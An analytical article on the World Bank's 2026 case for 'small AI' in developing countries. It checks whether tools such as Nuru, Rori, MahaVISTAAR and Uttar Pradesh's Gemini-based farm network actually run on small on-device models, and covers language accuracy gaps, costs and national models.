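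In Türkiye, pupils who practised with an ordinary chatbot did worse after losing access to it than pupils who had never had it. Many had used it to get answers instead of working them out. A version designed to prevent this largely avoided the harm. This supports the Bank's advice to keep teachers involved, and means that good results from one AI tutor are weak evidence of how pupils will do when they use a chatbot on their own.

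Tools for teachers have less evidence behind them. The Bank's researchers see strong potential in lesson planning, and surveys suggest that two in five teachers and school leaders worldwide already use AI. In Sierra Leone, teachers preferred an AI assistant on WhatsApp to searching the web, because they found its answers more relevant and it used less data. But teachers may like a tool even if it doesn't help their pupils learn more.

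Marking software has a better record. In a field experiment in Brazil, software graded pupils' essays and gave feedback on them. Teachers spent more time discussing structure and argument with their pupils, who then did better on a college entrance exam. Lesson-planning tools might help in the same way if teachers spend the time they save on teaching, but the Bank cites no comparable result in its discussion of them.

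## Whether small AI can do without frontier models

Banga's claim about frontier models can mean that poorer countries don't need to build them, or that they don't need to use them. The evidence supports the first reading, but it supports the second only for narrow jobs, such as recognising a diseased leaf. Most conversational tools for farmers, pupils or health workers have relied on large models built by foreign companies, apparently including the tool Banga saw in Uttar Pradesh.

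The first reading is easier to defend. Training a frontier model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the World Bank's World Development Report 2026, *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence*. Renting or adapting an existing model costs far less.

### Three ways to run a tool

The model behind a phone app can run on the phone itself, on a local server, or in a distant data centre, in which case the phone only sends the question and delivers the answer. The choice depends largely on the model's number of parameters, the numerical values that store what it has learned. The sizes in this table are the Bank's rough figures.

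| | On the phone | On a local server | In a distant data centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | Up to 10 billion | 10–100 billion | More than 100 billion |
| Memory | 2–20 GB | 20–200 GB | More than 200 GB |
| Connection | None | Local network | Constant internet |
| Main cost | Building or adapting the model | Hardware and staff | A fee for each use |
| Capability | Lowest overall, but can be high on one task | In between | Highest |
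| User's data | Can stay on the phone | Can stay in the country | Goes to the provider, often abroad |

The memory a model needs is roughly its number of parameters multiplied by the size of each one. At the usual precision of 16 bits, a parameter takes two bytes, so a language model with 3.8 billion parameters needs 7.6 GB. Developers can round each parameter to 4 bits, or half a byte, which cuts the total to 1.9 GB but usually reduces accuracy somewhat. A cheap smartphone with 4 GB of memory couldn't load the 16-bit version but might just have room for the 4-bit one. A leaf classifier with 5 million parameters at 16 bits would need only 10 MB, about as much as a few photographs.

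A basic phone without apps can't run any of these models. Its owner can still reach a large one by voice call, as with Ask Viamo Anything, a service that answers spoken questions from people who have no internet access or can't read. So people with the simplest phones may depend most on large, remote models.

The Bank's researchers count such services as small AI, and they also credit small AI with lower costs, faster answers and lower energy use than large AI. Those advantages come from using small models, so a service that passes every question to a large model doesn't get them. It may still be cheap if few people use it, because renting a model then costs less than running one. Owning a model pays off as use grows.

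### What the main examples run on

| Tool | Model | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Nuru (crop disease) | Small, on the phone, works offline | Predictive |
| Cough Against TB (tuberculosis screening, India) | Small, on the phone, works offline | Predictive |
| PROMPTS (advice for mothers, Kenya) | Meta's Llama adapted to Swahili, on its own server | Generative |
| MahaVISTAAR (farm advice, Maharashtra) | Interchangeable | Generative |
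| Uttar Pradesh farm network | Google's Gemini | Generative |
| Rori (maths tutor, Ghana) | Large, in the cloud | Scripted lessons plus a large model |
| English programme in Nigeria | GPT-4, through Microsoft Copilot | Generative |
| AI Consult (Penda Health, Kenya) | OpenAI's GPT-4o | Generative |

Nuru is the closest match to what Banga describes. A farmer photographs a leaf, and the phone identifies the disease without an internet connection. The Bank's researchers cite a study in which Nuru diagnosed two viral diseases of cassava more accurately than agricultural extension officers, who visit farms to give advice. The study doesn't show how well Nuru would work on other crops. Cough Against TB identified nine in ten people who had tuberculosis, according to its developer, Wadhwani AI, but that figure doesn't count the people it wrongly flagged.

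Most of the tools that hold a conversation are further down the table, including the two from the Nigerian and Kenyan trials. Those trials used GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which were leading models when they came out but are now well behind the frontier, so they can't show that a tool needs the newest model. Still, the researchers wanted a capable general assistant and rented one from a large American company.

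Advocates of small AI sometimes overlook that their examples rely on large models. In the World Bank's *Making AI Work for All* (2026), an online question session, one specialist described small AI as suited to low connectivity and limited computing. Her colleague then offered Rori, a Ghanaian maths tutor, as an example of AI in public services. United Nations University's *Small AI, Big Results* contrasts small AI with large language models and also gives Rori as an example. Rori works on cheap phones, but its model is large and pupils need a connection to use it.

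#### Uttar Pradesh

In January 2026 Banga told NDTV that the Uttar Pradesh tool was "running on phones with local compute". A year earlier, the state government and Google Cloud had announced a farm network powered by Gemini, Google's family of large models. CIO Insider's *Google Cloud Partners with UP Government to Launch Open Network for Agriculture* (2025) reported that farmers would use it by speaking in Hindi or another Indian language.

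The two are almost certainly the same system. Banga visited the state in May 2025, according to Deccan Herald's *Uttar Pradesh's resilient agriculture model global example for small farmers*, four months after the announcement. That October he shared a stage with Ruth Porat, president of Alphabet and Google. In the transcript published with the World Bank's *AgriConnect*, he said he had seen women in cooperatives using a "simple language-driven open platform that Google built". Google says its alliance with the Bank, which uses Gemini, builds on a pilot in Uttar Pradesh. The network is also part of the Bank-funded UP-AGREES project, according to *From Science to Scale* (2026), the International Rice Research Institute's account of a visit that August.

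A small model on the phone might recognise the leaf while Gemini handles the conversation, but none of these accounts describes the leaf tool in enough detail to tell. Google makes versions of Gemini that run on phones, but they need a much newer device than the 3G phone in Banga's story. His description may fit one part of the system, but it is misleading about the system as a whole.

The Bank's own wording is more careful. In a June story, the World Bank (2026) called the models behind the project's platform small AI because they can work on basic smartphones and low-bandwidth networks. A model running on a remote server can also meet that description, because a basic smartphone can reach it over a slow connection.

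#### Maharashtra

The state of Maharashtra launched the chatbot MahaVISTAAR in May 2025. A farmer asks a question by voice or text. The system translates it if necessary, searches sources such as research institutes and the agriculture department, and returns a short answer with its source. The World Bank's *Small AI Transforms Farming in India* (2026) cites MahaVISTAAR as an example of small AI.

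The model behind the farmers' chatbot could be large or small. IIIT Bangalore's *RFP Background and Program Overview*, part of a July 2025 tender for the next phase of the work, describes a chatbot that can use OpenAI's models, Gemini or models the state hosts itself. It also names Llama, Meta's open model, as the model that handles queries. It isn't clear which model farmers are using now.

### Languages

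Language models that advise farmers understand some languages better than others because they learn from text that is mostly in English and a few other languages. Models trained mainly on the Latin alphabet also tend to break words in other scripts into many small fragments, which can lose part of the meaning.

The Bank's researchers report that models were on average about 45 percentage points less accurate in 16 African languages than in English and French, on tasks that included maths problems and multiple-choice questions. The figure comes from a study by Adelani and colleagues, who tested models from 2024 and earlier. GPT-4o did best. The best open model, Google's Gemma 2 27B, achieved only 63 percent of GPT-4o's performance and is too big for an ordinary phone, so a general model small enough to fit on one would probably have done worse.

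The researchers also report that ChatGPT recognises only 10 to 20 percent of sentences in Hausa, which 94 million people in Nigeria speak. They don't say which version they mean, and a note to the passage says that the latest models are increasingly robust in languages such as the 13 official languages of Mali. So neither the Hausa figure nor the 45-point gap is a reliable measure of what models can do in late 2026. The gap has probably narrowed, but the Bank gives no newer figure.

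Dialects can reduce a model's accuracy even in widely spoken languages. In one Arabic test, replacing a single key word with its Egyptian equivalent cut a leading model's accuracy from 94 percent to about 65 percent. A farmer who speaks to a phone is more likely to use dialect than one who types a formal question.

Small general models have been weakest in local languages, which is awkward for the Bank's current message. Paschal Donohoe, one of its managing directors, argues that compact models on phones, working in local languages, could speed up growth in developing countries, according to Stan (2026), in *World Bank backs ‘small AI’ for developing countries*. Developers can improve small models in these languages by training them further on local text, as the makers of PROMPTS did for Swahili. But the Bank's researchers doubt that companies will do this for many African languages without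 public money, because the speakers can't pay enough to cover the cost.

### Small local tools or cheap access to large ones

Small local tools keep working when the signal drops, and a foreign supplier can't raise the price of each question. If the model runs in the country, the data can stay there too, which would address Banga's worry about governments restricting its export. A tool with one job is also easier to test, because a health ministry can check it against a few hundred known cases. It can even perform better, and the Bank's researchers cite a small model trained to spot hate speech on Nigerian Twitter that beat a far larger one at that task.

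The Bank gives similar advice to whole regions. Sub-Saharan Africa's greatest opportunity lies in affordable applications for low-bandwidth networks, according to *World Bank Tells Sub-Saharan Africa to Build Small AI, Not Frontier Systems* (Whitehead, 2026). Mahesh Uttamchandani, who leads the Bank's digital work in much of Asia, said small AI needn't compete with what larger countries produce, Fortune reported in *A World Bank expert thinks countries should leverage ‘small AI’* (Gordon, 2025).

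A narrow tool does only one job, so a farmer who grows cassava, maize and beans may need several. Somebody has to collect the photographs, train each model and keep it up to date. A general model can discuss all three crops, the weather and a loan application. As general models get cheaper and better at languages, the case for building narrow ones gets weaker.

Porat comes close to this view, though she didn't say that narrow tools were unnecessary. At the AgriConnect event, she said Google's pilot had reached 13,000 farmers and should expand to millions, then to any country that wanted it. She added that governments could use the same platform to support health workers and teachers. Google has a commercial interest in this outcome because it sells access to Gemini, but that doesn't make the argument wrong.

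Price is already a weak reason not to rent a model. The cost of output from a model about as capable as the first ChatGPT fell from about $20 to a few cents between 2022 and 2024. Better models can also prevent mistakes. In 2024 slides about an Indian farm chatbot, Namita Singh reported tests in which GPT-4 Turbo, then a frontier model, ranked the information the chatbot had found. The share of answers with invented claims fell from 23 percent to zero, and the share with irrelevant information fell from 37 to 3 percent, but the answers cost six times as much.

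The progress that makes large models cheaper also makes small ones more capable. In 2022 the smallest model that could match the first ChatGPT had 540 billion parameters, but by 2024 one with 3.8 billion could do it. A job that needs a data centre today may run on a phone in a few years, so a government that rents a model now may not have to keep renting it.

The better objections to relying on a hosted model are that some users have no signal and that a supplier abroad can change its terms or withdraw the model. A mixture of offline and hosted models makes sense for many services. Wadhwani AI built the offline cough test, which suits health workers who may have no connection when screening a village. It also uses OpenAI's GPT-4o mini for a chatbot that gives weather information to the staff of Indian farm call centres, who do have a connection.

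#### Predictive AI in the back office

The 2026 report makes its most confident claims about predictive AI in back-office work, meaning the administration behind a public service, where it finds large potential payoffs. Farmers and patients may never see this kind of AI. In Kenya, for example, the courts use AI to assign more than 10,000 cases a year to over 1,500 mediators, which has helped reduce a backlog. The researchers are more cautious about tools that deal directly with the public, because governments have less evidence to help them choose among those tools.

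This seems to conflict with the Bank's praise for MahaVISTAAR, a generative chatbot that advises farmers directly. The two positions are compatible if a wrong answer about market prices does less harm than a wrong diagnosis, and the researchers recommend a higher standard where the stakes are higher. But MahaVISTAAR also advises on pests and diseases, and a farmer could lose the crop by following wrong advice.

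The Bank's main evidence of success is that farmers downloaded the app more than 3 million times "in just a few months". *AI Farmer* (Pawar, 2026) put the total at just over one million in mid-June, more than a year after the launch and about ten weeks before the Bank's story. Downloads may have tripled over the summer, or the two figures may count different things, but neither figure measures whether the advice was right.

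### National and regional models

Some governments want their own models to serve their languages and keep control of their data. Jon Omund Revhaug, the Asia head of the telecoms company Telenor, said smaller countries had "ample opportunity" to invest in sovereign AI, according to Gordon. In *World Bank warns developing countries have narrow window to embrace AI*, Gaurav Nayyar, a co-author of the Bank's 2026 report, told Fitzgerald that models trained from scratch on local languages and dialects now do better in them than some other models, which he didn't name.

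The cost depends on how much a country builds for itself. India's government gave Sarvam AI access to more than 4,000 advanced Nvidia chips for six months, and in February 2026 the company launched two models trained entirely in India, the larger with 105 billion parameters. Latin America's Latam-GPT is a cheaper adaptation of Meta's Llama 3, though nearly 200 professionals from 15 countries worked on it. Maharashtra has launched a model for a single tribal language, Bhili, according to AI Spectrum India.

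In webindia123's *World Bank says India should scale small AI applications* (2026), Vincent Belinga, a senior economist at the Bank, recommends that India spread existing tools first and invest in frontier models only where it has an advantage, because it has other needs to pay for. If he is right about India, the case against building frontier models is even stronger for Malawi. A modest regional model for languages that foreign companies neglect could still be worth the money.

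Adapting an open model gives a country considerable control. Meta can't take back a copy of Llama that already runs on a server in Nairobi. But the next version may not be free, and the Bank's researchers find that the share of notable new models that are open has fallen steadily since 2020. MahaVISTAAR's design offers cheaper protection than a national model. If a supplier raises its prices or leaves, the state can switch to another, or to a model on its own servers.
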